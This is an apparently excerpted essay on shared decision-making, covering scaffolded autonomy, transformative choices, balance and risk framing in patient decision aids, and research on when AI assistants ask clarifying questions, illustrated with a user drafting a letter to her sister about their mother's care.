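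The assumption that people already have a preference to be found is hard to give up, even for those who reject it in principle. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that assistants should help people construct preferences, but it tests this on simulated shoppers who each have a target item from the start.

### Making values precise with other people's help

A patient whose values are too general for her case may need help applying them. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) defends "scaffolded autonomy", a view Wilkinson and Levy had developed earlier, on which a decision made with such help can still be her own. An older view treats this help as suspect because it holds that a decision is most her own when she reaches it independently. People buying a house consult websites, relatives who have bought one, and a lawyer, and nobody thinks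 this makes the purchase less their own. Yet the formal process of medical consent centres on one conversation with a doctor.

Wilkinson and Levy hold that people depend on others both to understand complicated choices and to "give precision" to their own values. The woman who puts family first has a real value, but she can't yet use it to decide what to do. A friend might ask whether she would be content to miss the wedding if it gave her a better chance of five more years. Her answer makes the value more precise. On this account, the friend's question is part of how she comes to govern her own life, and she would have less autonomy without it.

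Allen and colleagues think that a language model could provide some of this support. In their proposal, a doctor first discusses the patient's goals with her. The patient then talks to a clinically validated system at home, for as long as she likes, about the treatments and what matters to her. The system writes a report of her questions and any gaps in her understanding, and the doctor goes over these with her before she consents.

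Several precise versions may fit the same general value. "Family comes first", for example, doesn't determine how many weeks of risk now are worth a year later. Allen and colleagues discuss this using the idea of "formative autonomy", which they take from Raskoff's *Nudges and Hard Choices*. A person exercises formative autonomy when she settles her values by choosing, instead of applying values she had already settled.

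Allen and colleagues therefore warn that a language model might resolve an ambiguity too early, even without recommending anything. If its questions always set length of life against quality of life, and in a certain order, a patient who has not decided how much of one she would give up for the other may adopt the trade-off that the questions imply. She might have reached the same trade-off on her own, but she would have lost the chance to set it herself. They suggest that the model offer several ways of weighing the values, ask the patient for her own reasoning, and leave her room to form a preference. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test it with patients.

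Shared decision-making seems to rest on the idea that the doctor contributes information and the patient contributes her preferences. But if she constructs those preferences as he informs her, frames the options and asks what she wants, then he has helped shape them. Slovic reports that the philosopher MacLean drew a more radical conclusion from this, that the usual rationale for shared decision-making fails.

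MacLean's objection counts against the version of patient choice that Emanuel and Emanuel criticised, which assumes the patient's values are already formed. It is weaker against the general case for letting her decide. The President's Commission wanted doctors to respect her choice for its own sake, and that reason still applies even if she had no preference before choosing. MacLean wanted doctors to stay involved and help construct preferences consciously, in a longer and more interactive conversation, without dominating the patient.

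Slovic suggests that doctor and patient compare reasons and work out a rationale that the patient could live with if things went badly. Different rationales could be equally legitimate if doctor and patient had thought them through. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic made a similar proposal in *Valuing Environmental Resources* for surveys that ask the public to put a price on wetlands or clean air. They wanted survey designers to see themselves as architects building a defensible value rather than archaeologists uncovering one.

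### Choices that change the chooser

In all these cases, the patient can at least consider what each option would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that this is impossible for some choices, such as having a first child. According to Paul, a person who has never had a child cannot know what it would be like for her, however much she reads or asks. Having the child may also change what she cares about most. She cannot work out the value of that future by imagining it, and it is unclear whether her current preferences or her later ones should count.

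She can ask how things turned out for people like her, as patients often do, and a good decision aid may include such evidence. Paul argues that facts about other people do not tell her what the experience would be like for her, and that relying on them alone would leave her own point of view out of the most personal of decisions. Paul suggests that she can ask whether she wants to find out what the new life would be like. She can have a preference about that beforehand, even if she cannot have one about the life itself.

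Some medical choices are like this, such as whether a deaf adult should have a cochlear implant. The lung cancer patient with no preference is different because she may know quite well what both futures hold but have no ranking of them. More information, or more vivid information, could help the deaf adult a little, but it could not settle the choice.

*Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999), a paper on decision analysis, argues that formal methods of weighing outcomes can be unhelpful when a person cannot picture the experience that a choice would bring. It supports the organisational theorist James March's view that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting. A patient can experiment with a tablet that she can stop taking, but not with a mastectomy. An AI assistant's user has an easier choice in one respect, because she can read three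 versions of a letter before deciding on one, although she cannot try out the experience of having sent it.

### What getting it right means in each case

The woman whose stroke has damaged her speech has already decided which treatment she wants, and her doctor succeeds if he identifies it. He might use picture cards or questions that she can answer with a nod, and she will know if he is wrong. Similarly, a user may have decided to propose a care home but be unable to find the words. An assistant can reasonably guess what she wants to say, because she too will recognize a wrong guess and can correct it.

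Matching a person's stated preference is the wrong aim when the person lacks facts. If a woman chooses radiation because she wrongly thinks that most patients die in surgery, a doctor who simply gives it to her has failed her. He should arrange the treatment she would want if she understood the figures, which he can find out by explaining them and asking again. Similarly, suppose a user wants a letter demanding that her sister pay half of the care home fees, because she believes her sister is legally bound to pay. If she is mistaken, a letter that says exactly what she asked for would serve her badly, and the assistant should raise the point before she sends it.

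When a person's values conflict or are too general to settle a choice, several readings may be acceptable, but some are still wrong. If a patient says "family comes first" and mentions a wedding, a doctor who treats her words as a case for surgery and forgets the wedding has misread her. His reading has to account for everything she has told him matters, and she has to be able to accept it for her own reasons. Similarly, if a user wants help writing to her sister and says she wants to "be fair" to her, an assistant might draft a letter that lists who has done which weekends, or one that begins by asking how the sister is coping. Either could be right, but the assistant should explain how it got from fairness to the letter it drafted, so that the user can say if she meant something else.

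When a person has no preference until she chooses, no interpretation of what she wants can be accurate, because there is nothing yet for it to match. A doctor can still get the facts wrong, leave out an option or hurry her. Getting it right then depends on whether she understood the options, knew that the choice was open, and decided for reasons she could give. If such a user accepts an assistant's draft, her acceptance doesn't prove that the assistant understood her. The assistant would do better to tell her that the draft could take other directions. This would be tiresome for a birthday message if she doesn't mind what tone it takes, but more reasonable for a letter that could divide a family.

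The helper usually doesn't know which of these people he is dealing with. One way to find out is to present the same choice twice in different words. A doctor can check that the patient understands the figures, then describe the treatments once by how many people survive and once by how many die. If she gives the same answer both times, she probably has a preference. If she understands both descriptions but her answer changes, he has no good reason to record either answer as what she wants. An assistant can do something similar by describing two possible letters in a sentence each. A user who picks one at once may have known all along or may have just made up her mind, but a user who says both are right hasn't decided yet.

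## When a choice should be put to the patient or user

Doctors don't have time to consult patients about every decision, and most patients would not want them to. *Navigating ethical challenges of conducting randomized clinical trials on COVID-19* gives a common test, under which a decision should be shared when the situation is uncertain, at least two options are clinically reasonable, and there is no compelling reason to choose one over the other. *Shared decision-making in the context of COVID-19* also includes decisions that depend on the patient's preferences and values. Informed consent applies more widely, because a doctor needs it even when there is only one treatment to offer.

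The choice of whether to have a hand transplant easily meets these tests. Someone who has lost both hands can use prostheses, manage without them, or ask for a transplant. A transplanted hand may eventually feel and grip, but the patient must take drugs that suppress the immune system for life, and some recipients have needed a second amputation. The evidence is also limited. Hargraves, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *The role of the purposeful shared decision making model*, point out that no quality-of-life research using validated scales compares transplants with prostheses.

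High stakes are a reason to take time over a choice like this one, but some dangerous situations offer no choice. A severed artery, for example, leaves the patient nothing to weigh. High stakes can also make people less eager to decide. *Decision making preferences in the medical encounter* describes an experiment with imaginary cases in which people wanted the doctor to have more control over a life-threatening disease than over a minor one. In another, patients were more likely to prefer a shared style for psychological problems and questions of lifestyle. So patients may be most inclined to leave a decision to the doctor when the case for sharing it is strongest.

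Doctors can also be too quick to conclude that only one option is reasonable. According to *Shared decision-making in palliative cancer care*, a review of interview studies, clinicians may see sharing the decision as less relevant when a guideline recommends a treatment, even if the evidence for the recommendation is limited. But a patient near the end of life may still have to weigh a small chance of more time against severe side effects, and she can't get that judgment from a guideline. If one treatment is better on everything she cares about, the doctor should say so, because presenting the options as equal would mislead her.

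Some decisions have one part that the doctor and patient should share and another that should be left to the doctor. *Refining MediQuit*, a paper on a tool that helps patients stop unnecessary medicines, separates technical problems, which have a largely correct solution, from choices that depend on values. Patients generally want more say in these choices than in the technical problems. For example, a patient might decide to stop taking sleeping tablets and let the doctor work out how quickly to reduce the dose.

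### Emergencies and patients who prefer not to decide

*The impact of shared decision-making on the treatment of anxiety* lists three situations in which shared decision-making may not be appropriate: an emergency in which someone is at risk of harm, an illness that seriously impairs the patient's judgment, and a patient who would rather leave the decision to the clinician. A relative can sometimes take the patient's place.

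The exception for emergencies may be narrower than it looks. *Time for a paradigm shift in shared decision-making* surveyed trauma and emergency surgeons about which situations suit shared decisions, and 84 said any situation did if the patient or a substitute could talk. Only 11 said no situation in their field was suitable. The condition they named most often was appendicitis or diverticular disease, which is urgent but usually leaves time for a conversation. These are surgeons' opinions, and the survey did not track patient outcomes.

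Patients who don't want to decide are a harder case. Kuehlmeyer and colleagues describe a debate over whether doctors should share decisions with the parents of a gravely ill newborn. Critics fear that sharing overburdens parents, and that those who agree to stop life support may feel guilty afterward. Defenders reply that parents are the most affected and that taking part may help them grieve. The interviews can't settle this, because parents described deliberating with the doctor as equals in only two of the 16 studies.

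The burden of deciding is a strong objection to a doctor who lists the options and leaves the family to choose alone. It seems weaker against a doctor who first asks how much the parents want to be involved. But even asking can burden them. Once a mother knows that she could decide whether to switch off the ventilator, leaving the decision to the doctor is also her choice, and she may feel guilty about that too.

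Most doctors the President's Commission surveyed underestimated how much say patients wanted, so a doctor who guesses which parents would rather not be asked may guess wrong. Briefly asking parents how involved they want to be seems less risky, unless there is no time. Hargraves and colleagues accept that the weight of a decision can make patients suffer, and they take this as a reason to give patients more help with it.

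### Fitting the conversation to the problem

The help a patient needs depends on why he finds the decision hard. Hargraves and colleagues give the example of choosing an antidepressant after the first one has failed. Comparing benefits and side effects is useful if the patient wants the drug that suits him best. It is much less useful if he has thought for years that taking an antidepressant is a sign of weakness, because he first has to accept taking one.

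The purposeful shared decision-making model draws on the philosopher John Dewey. Doctor and patient work out together what is wrong in the patient's situation and what action it calls for. The model distinguishes four kinds of difficulty, each with its own kind of conversation.

| What makes the decision hard | What the clinician does | Possible example in hand transplantation |
|---|---|---|
| The options have many good and bad effects. | Helps the patient weigh the effects that concern her. | She compares a sense of touch with the risks of lifelong drugs. |
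| The patient is in conflict with herself or with others. | Helps people voice the conflict and negotiate. | She wants surgery, but her husband dreads the months of caring for her. |
| Practical circumstances stand in the way. | Solves problems with her. | Nobody in the family can move near the hospital during her recovery. |
| The decision touches on who she is. | Helps her tell her story and reflect on it. | She wonders whether a stranger's hand could feel like hers. |

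In *Problem‐based shared decision making*, Montori, Ruissen and colleagues (2022) looked for shared decision-making conversations in 100 filmed appointments between patients with type 2 diabetes and their clinicians, and found at least one in 86 of the appointments. Weighing alternatives made up 33% of the conversations, negotiating conflicts 30%, solving problems 36%, and reflecting on the patient's life 1%. The standard steps, from telling the patient that she has a choice to making the decision, occurred in order in at most 16 appointments.

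The figure of 86 is much higher than most research would suggest, partly because the definition is broader. Some of the researchers developed the model, and 69 of the appointments came from the half of a trial in which clinicians had a tool for sharing decisions. The researchers didn't examine whether patients were better off. Still, the study gives a good reason not to equate sharing with comparing a list of options. Problem solving in this model differs from the technical kind in the MediQuit paper. A doctor can calculate a dose alone, but he needs a patient to tell him about her job before he can work out how she will inject insulin during a night shift.

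The same distinction applies to the user who wants help writing to her sister about their mother's care. If she is comparing the likely effects of three letters, a list of them would help. But she may be unsure whether she has any right to complain, or may not know which weekends her sister is free. An assistant that asks her to pick a letter assumes that her problem is weighing options.

### Ask, guess or show alternatives

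When a request is unclear, an assistant can ask a question, guess and produce a draft, or show several possibilities. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that weighs how ambiguous the request is, how much harm a wrong action would do, and how much effort a question demands of the user. The assistant estimates how much better its action would be, on average, after hearing the answer, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort.

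In the letter example, suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to a request for help with the weekends, 0.3 to a complaint and 0.2 to a care home proposal. A wrong draft wastes 10 minutes of the user's time, and a question takes 1 minute. If the assistant guesses the most likely letter, it is wrong half the time, so guessing wastes 0.5 × 10 = 5 minutes on average.

A question that she could certainly answer would cost only 1 minute. But she may reply that she doesn't know, and then the assistant has to guess after all. If she can answer with probability *q*, asking costs on average

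1 + (1 − *q*) × 5 minutes.

This is less than 5 minutes only when *q* is greater than 0.2. If she has an even chance of being able to answer, asking takes an average of 3.5 minutes and is clearly worthwhile. If her chance is 1 in 10, asking takes an average of 5.5 minutes, so the assistant should guess.

By this calculation, guessing is better for most small requests. If the assistant were 90% sure of the weekend letter, guessing would lose the user 1 minute on average, and asking could never lose them less. Nor could asking save time over guessing on a birthday message that takes a minute to fix. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026), a position paper without data, makes the related proposal that an assistant should prioritise uncertainties that could change what it recommends.

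Showing alternatives takes longer to read but may help a user who can't answer an open question. Suppose she takes two minutes in total to read a one-sentence description of each letter. Showing her the descriptions is better than asking the one-minute question only if it raises her chance of answering by more than 0.2. An increase of that size is plausible. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, and all of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. When people asked for examples, they then stated a preference 85% of the time. The figure would probably be lower for the letter, because questions about a family quarrel are harder than questions about a sweater.

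Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In the games, guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point and guessing a disease correctly earned 10, so the assistant had more reason to ask about the disease. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, all of these tasks had a right answer for the assistant to find.

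### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts the 10 minutes a user loses when she notices that a draft is wrong, but not the harm of sending her sister the wrong letter. This omission makes guessing look better than asking for the users who are worst at spotting mistakes. If a user would notice only one wrong draft in five, guessing would seem to lose her an average of 1 minute instead of 5, and asking could no longer save her time, however well she could answer.

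A better calculation would take that into account. Dong and colleagues' version can, because it scores an action by how well it fits what the user really wants, but it requires her to want something definite. If her intention is half-formed, 0.5 is at most the probability that she will settle on the weekend letter, not that she already means it, and that probability may depend on what the assistant asks. If the assistant asks whether she wants help with the weekends, she may say yes, but she might have said yes just as readily to a question about care homes. The calculation would count either reply as a successful answer that took one minute.

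So the calculation works well when a user has left out a detail she knows, but poorly when she hasn't made up her mind. Much of the research concerns the first kind of user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for example, a language model plays the user and is told that it asked an ambiguous question and knows "exactly" what it meant.

### How often assistants ask

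Language models have mostly asked users for very little clarification. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of real conversations with chatbots, using GPT-4o-mini to label what each side was doing. The assistants asked for clarification significantly less often than users had to correct or rephrase, and they often compensated by writing more than the user had asked for. In a comparison set of conversations between humans, the people in the assistant's role also rarely sought clarification, at a rate of only 2%.

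Models sometimes fail to ask even when they can tell that a question is unclear. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked to judge the questions, most models recognised ambiguous ones reasonably well, often with 60% to 80% accuracy. But the models asked a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their responses when they simply had to answer. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, since many models also called clear questions ambiguous. An assistant could also reasonably list the actresses instead of asking which film the user meant. All ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

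A newer model did no better on requests that were missing more information. For *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), researchers removed details from complete requests and showed 100 of the resulting vague ones to two people. Both would have asked a question first in at least 96% of cases. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-27B asked first in about 2%. The two people saw the complete request beside the vague one, which made the missing details easy to notice, but this can hardly explain such a large difference.

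Models ask more when they carry out longer tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested models on simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of 100 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as which quarter's data to use, while Claude tended to ask broader ones, such as what format the user wanted. So whether a user gets a say depends a good deal on which model she uses.

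Asking more often does not always help. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants support people's control over their own affairs, gives models credit for asking when a request lacks crucial information, but deducts 4 points out of 10 if the questions miss the most important gap. Models can also ask too much. Saracay and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked simulated shoppers, who could answer anything, a median of nine questions. That many would wear out a real shopper who couldn't answer them all.

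Developers can train a model to choose its questions better. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, hid details from image descriptions and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In 456 sessions, 76 people then tried to get an assistant to reproduce a picture. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and they finished sooner and got closer to the picture. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, so the extra reading offset part of the benefit of answering fewer. Participants could look at the picture throughout, and the researchers acknowledge that people with uncertain or changing preferences might respond differently.

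### After the user has answered

A question can also change how carefully the user reads what comes next. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with an assistant's help. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the assistant's recommendations in advance, and two of each person's three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements. For example, one person wanted a lock she could install herself and needed it within a week. The recommended lock met the first requirement but would take two weeks to arrive.

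People who had answered questions felt the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied with it than people who had answered none. They also spent less time reading the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged, 52% compared with 39%. They were more willing to accept correct recommendations too, so the questions seem to have made them less critical in general.

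The effect was strongest on the subjects the assistant had asked about. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a fault in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed a topic and see their answer reflected in the result, they regard it as settled. The recommendations also matched their stated preferences in those parts, which alone may have made them read less closely. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

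The study does not show that assistants should stop asking questions. The researchers planted the same number of faults for both groups, whereas in ordinary use a good question would prevent some mistakes. The decisions were also imaginary, and people might read more carefully before signing a real lease. But the study casts doubt on the assumption that users who have answered a question will catch the assistant's remaining mistakes. If an assistant asks the woman writing to her sister whether she wants a warm or a firm tone, and she chooses warm, she may be more willing to accept a warm letter that proposes a care home. Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants show which parts of a response still rest on assumptions, including, in her case, the care home.

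## Presenting options without favouring one

Decision aids can change what patients choose. By 2003, researchers had evidence that fewer patients had hysterectomies or surgery for slipped discs once they knew about the alternatives. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, explain that researchers welcomed such changes when the aid was unbiased, but worried that people could also use aids to present biased information. The number of operations might fall in either case, so finding out whether an aid informed patients or pushed them requires looking at how it presents the options.

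### What balance requires

The IPDAS standards required balance for years without properly defining it. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013) found 40 relevant articles, only 12 of which defined balance, and combined those definitions into one. Under this definition, a balanced aid presents all the relevant options and the information about them completely and without bias, in both content and layout, so that readers can take in the information without bias too. *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) extended the definition to information about the illness itself, and added that the presentation should be based on evidence, draw attention to what is important, and not favour one option over another.

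A balanced aid for a slipped disc would set surgery, medication and no treatment side by side, usually in a table with a column for each, so that a patient can compare the pain relief or recovery time. The writer would give the good and bad features equal weight and leave the reader to judge them. She could write "surgery relieves pain sooner" if that is true, but not "surgery offers the best chance of getting your life back".

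Researchers disagree about whether a decision aid should always include doing nothing as an option. Sometimes no doctor would consider it reasonable, as with bacterial meningitis. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest that in such cases the aid should explain what would happen without treatment but not offer doing nothing as a reasonable choice.

The case for balance is that weighing every consequence of every option takes a lot of effort, so people use shortcuts, such as settling on the first option that seems good enough. They also tend to overlook missing information. If a decision aid leaves out a side effect of one drug, most readers will not ask about it, and the drug will look better than it is.

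### How researchers test for balance

Researchers usually test whether a decision aid is balanced by asking its readers. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies in which at least ten people had rated an aid's balance, typically on a five-point scale. The share who found the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. Layout seemed to make a large difference. Each of the six aids that set the options side by side was rated completely balanced by at least 70% of its readers, compared with at most 57% for the other four.

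These ratings measure whether an aid looks fair. A neat table can leave out a serious harm and still look fair to readers who do not know about it. The aids also covered different decisions, so the layout may not explain the whole gap.

Patients who have already chosen are poor judges of balance for another reason. A fair account of surgery's risks may seem hostile to someone set on surgery and too kind to someone who dreads it. An undecided patient has less reason to see a slant that isn't there, and is also the most likely to be swayed by a real one. Abhyankar and colleagues give only one percentage for each aid, so their results don't show what undecided readers thought.

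Martin and colleagues found many more studies by 2021. Of the 64 articles they reviewed, 42 measured balance, but only eight examined how a presentation might introduce bias. Martin and colleagues recommend more experiments, along with judgements from both patients and experts. For example, researchers might give two groups the same facts in different layouts. If the groups chose differently, at least one layout would be influencing them.

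*Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids* examined 21 aids for early breast cancer and judged 19 of them unbalanced. Nine gave one treatment more space than the others, and 17 listed more drawbacks for some treatments than for others. Of the 16 aids with statistics, only five presented them in a similar way for each option.

By contrast, 96% of the 51 aids in *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* met the IPDAS requirement to present positive and negative features in a balanced way. The breast cancer aids may have been worse, but a reviewer judging overall balance will probably pass many aids that would fail a count of words and features. A claim that an aid is balanced therefore means little unless readers know how reviewers assessed it.

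### Stating the chances

Most treatments only change the odds of an outcome, and the way a decision aid states those odds can favour one option even when every figure is correct. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) recommends numbers over words, because "rare" could mean 1 in 100 to one patient and 1 in 10,000 to another. In trials of decision aids, patients who saw numerical chances were about 1.7 times as likely to understand the risks accurately as those who did not.

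Doctors also need to say which group of people a percentage refers to, so that patients don't misunderstand it. For example, a doctor tells a patient that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. He means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take it will have them, but she may think she will have problems in a third to a half of her own sexual encounters.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 people with some illness die within ten years, and that a drug reduces this to 15. An aid could describe the result in any of these ways:

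| Form | Statement |
|---|---|
| Deaths with and without the drug | 15 of 100 die with the drug, and 20 of 100 without it. |
| Absolute reduction | The drug lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points. |
| Relative reduction | The drug lowers the risk of death by 25%, because (20 − 15) ÷ 20 = 0.25. |
| Survival | The drug raises survival from 80 in 100 to 85 in 100. |
| Number needed to treat | For every 20 people who take the drug, one avoids death. |

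All five are true, but the relative reduction in deaths makes the benefit seem largest, and it doesn't show how common the deaths were. A drug that reduced deaths from 20 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000 would also lower the risk by 25%, but it would save five people in 10,000 instead of five in 100. The drug that saves five in 100 increases survival from 80% to 85%, a relative gain of only about 6%. Trevena and colleagues therefore recommend giving the absolute risks, and the difference between them if possible. They are wary of the number needed to treat because patients understand it poorly.

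The worst bias comes from mixing relative and absolute figures. Suppose the drug also raises the risk of serious bleeding from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100. The drug sounds excellent if it is described as "cuts deaths by 25%, and 2 more patients in 100 have a serious bleed", but alarming if it is described as "prevents 5 deaths in 100 but doubles the risk of a serious bleed". An aid should use the same form for benefits and harms, and for every option.

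Risks that are being compared should also have the same denominator. If an aid gives one risk as 1 in 25 and another as 1 in 50, the reader has to work out that the first is larger. In a national survey, about a quarter of American adults could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. In *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021) advise against using the "1 in x" form at all because it also makes risks seem higher. They suggest giving both risks out of 1,000 if one is below 1% and the other is above it.

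Risks also grow with time, so comparing a ten-year figure for surgery with a five-year figure for medication makes surgery look worse than it is. When trials differ in length like this, Bonner and colleagues would use the five-year results for both treatments, even though this leaves out some evidence.

An aid should also state the result both as deaths and as survival (15 die and 85 live), since people in the lung cancer experiment chose differently depending on which they saw. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists this practice among the IPDAS items.

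Some patients will still struggle. Bonner and colleagues report that 19% of adults in 23 countries can do only simple operations such as counting and basic arithmetic, and they suggest doing the calculations for readers and explaining what the numbers mean. But that explanation can bring the bias back. In one study, women were more inclined to choose a treatment to reduce their risk of breast cancer when told the risk was above average than when told it was below average, although the risk was the same.

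Once an aid follows these rules, its exact design may matter less. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* found no difference in understanding between several well-designed text and visual formats, though it tested only for medium-sized differences. Women with low health literacy understood the survival figures less well whichever format they saw.

### Whether any presentation is neutral

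A decision aid can follow every rule about numbers and still favour an option through what it includes or leaves out. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, examined 20 aids from a list based on the IPDAS standards and found that 12 did not discuss some branches of the decision. Many offered two options when the patient had more, and could group several alternatives under "do not take". A patient who turns down a drug might want to wait, try a different drug or change her diet, but such an aid describes all of these only as refusal. Of the 198 aids in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?*, 83 had just two options. Two may be the right number for some of those decisions, but a reader could not tell from the aid alone.

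Someone also chooses which features of the treatments a decision aid compares. If an aid for breast cancer covers survival and side effects but not time off work, a patient who supports herself may not think to ask about time off, or may conclude that the treatments do not differ in that respect.

Equal space causes a different problem when the options are unequal. If one treatment has six known side effects and another has two, an aid can list the same number for each only by dropping four real harms or padding the shorter list. Some of the unequal lists in the breast cancer aids may therefore have been accurate. Completeness seems a better rule than equal space. An option can fairly look worse because of the facts about it, as long as the writer looked equally hard for the benefits and harms of each.

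Patient stories are harder to handle. They can show a reader what recovery from an operation is like, which a percentage can't, but they can also be very persuasive. Trevena and colleagues describe an experiment on heart bypass surgery, which was the most effective treatment on offer but also invasive and risky. Of the people who read no stories, 58% chose the surgery, compared with 37% of those who read a proportionate mix of positive and negative stories and 34% of those who read a disproportionate mix. Including stories lowered the share who chose surgery by more than 20 points, and making the mix proportionate hardly changed that.

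The experiment does not show which group chose better. People may have learned something about surgery from the stories that was missing from the figures, or the stories may have distracted them from the figures. A related experiment gives some support to the distraction explanation. When people saw the statistics as pictographs (rows of symbols, some marked to show how many patients an outcome affects) and took a quiz on them, the stories had no significant effect. Trevena and colleagues advise caution with stories, and suggest adding pictographs to any that describe benefits or risks. The evidence was already conflicting when researchers drew up the original IPDAS checklist, and they left stories out.

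Some writers think an aid shouldn't be neutral when the patient arrives with a false belief. If most of her friends have had a particular operation and she assumes everybody needs it, an even-handed table may leave her about as biased as before. They think the aid should lean the other way so that she ends up with a balanced picture. Critics reply that the aid can correct common misconceptions in a separate section and keep the comparison even. This seems safer, because the writer of an aid can't know which way each reader leans, and a slant meant to correct one patient's belief would mislead another.

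Abhyankar and colleagues accept that all information has to be framed somehow, and that avoiding all influence is very difficult. But people can still check whether a writer followed the procedure. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* scored five aids from 1 to 4 on items such as whether readers could compare the options over the same time period and with the same denominator. One aid scored 4 for letting readers compare good and bad features but 1 on every item about probabilities, so its developers would know what to fix. A reviewer can find a missing option or a mismatched time frame without first deciding what a perfectly neutral page would look like.

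### Decision aids that language models write

Within seconds, a language model can produce something that looks like a decision aid. *Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management* compares five aids generated by AI systems with five developed by health experts. All cover treatment for endometriosis, a condition in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. All ten stated the decision and gave the pros and cons of each option. Four of the AI aids and three of the expert aids gave the options comparable levels of detail.

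The AI aids did much worse on the evidence behind the options. None reported uncertainty about outcomes, whereas three of the experts' aids gave figures for it and the other two described it in words. None of the AI aids gave a date, disclosed funding, or explained what living with the results of a treatment would be like. Only Perplexity's aid cited evidence, and it was also the only one to describe the options in unequal detail. Ten aids are too few to rank AI systems against experts, but they show that describing options in equal detail doesn't reliably indicate quality, because a model can easily write paragraphs of similar length whether or not the evidence for each treatment is similar.

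Chatbots' ordinary health information has the same weakness. *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* assessed six chatbots' answers about an eye disease that diabetes can cause. Most had a median score of 4 out of 5 for overall quality, but all scored low on a four-point test of transparency, which includes naming sources and dates. Perplexity had the highest median on that test, 1.2, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao had 0.2.

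In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, rheumatologists had more serious doubts about accuracy. They rated a model's advice on ten cases of childhood arthritis on a three-point scale (1 unacceptable, 2 acceptable, 3 excellent), and it averaged 2.3 for safety but only 1.7 for factual consistency. They also rated whether the treatments were appropriate and whether the advice acknowledged what the patient had said. None of the four ratings covered balance, so a model's advice could score well on all of them and still favour one drug.

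Models may do better at rewriting material that experts have already approved, though this has risks too. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis et al., 2026) describes a Korean study in which a model simplified consent documents for liver surgery. The sentences became shorter and easier to read, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. However, doctors' own paperwork is not a high standard. The paper also cites a study in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, described six operations more completely and accurately than the surgeons' documentation did.

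Koliou and colleagues also point out that the same system may answer differently when someone repeats or rephrases a question. A reviewer can check a printed leaflet once and know what every patient will read. With a chatbot, she would have to check many answers to the same question, and a patient might still get one that leaves out an option.

### A balanced menu for the letter

If the user writing to her sister gets only a finished draft, she is worse off than someone reading a poor decision aid, who at least learns that there is a decision to make. Adding "I could also make this a complaint" under the draft would still favour the first option, because it would have a whole letter and the complaint only half a line.

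The assistant also has to come up with the options itself. A doctor can usually take hers from trials and guidelines, and a colleague can notice if she leaves one out, but no guideline lists the letters a user might send her sister. The request for help, the complaint and the care-home proposal are all based on the assumption that the user does most of the caring. If her sister does most of it, the user may want a letter offering to do more, which the assistant would have left out even if it described the other three fairly.

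A more balanced reply might look like this:

| Letter | What it would say | What might come of it | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for help | You'd like your sister to take on some of the care. | You get some rest. | She says she can't. |
| Offer help | You'd like to take on more yourself. | She gets some rest. | You promise more than you can manage. |
| Talk about the past year | How you feel about who has done what. | You understand each other better. | One of you feels blamed. |
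| Suggest a care home | Why you think Mum needs more care than the family can give. | Mum has trained staff nearby. | Mum or your sister hates the idea. |
| No letter for now | Nothing yet, or you phone her instead. | You have time to think. | Things carry on as they are. |

The assistant could also tell her that she can combine these options or ask for something else. This matters more here than in most medical decisions, because one letter can both offer help and suggest a care home, whereas a patient can't have both a mastectomy and a lumpectomy on the same breast. A table with separate rows makes the choices look more mutually exclusive than they are.

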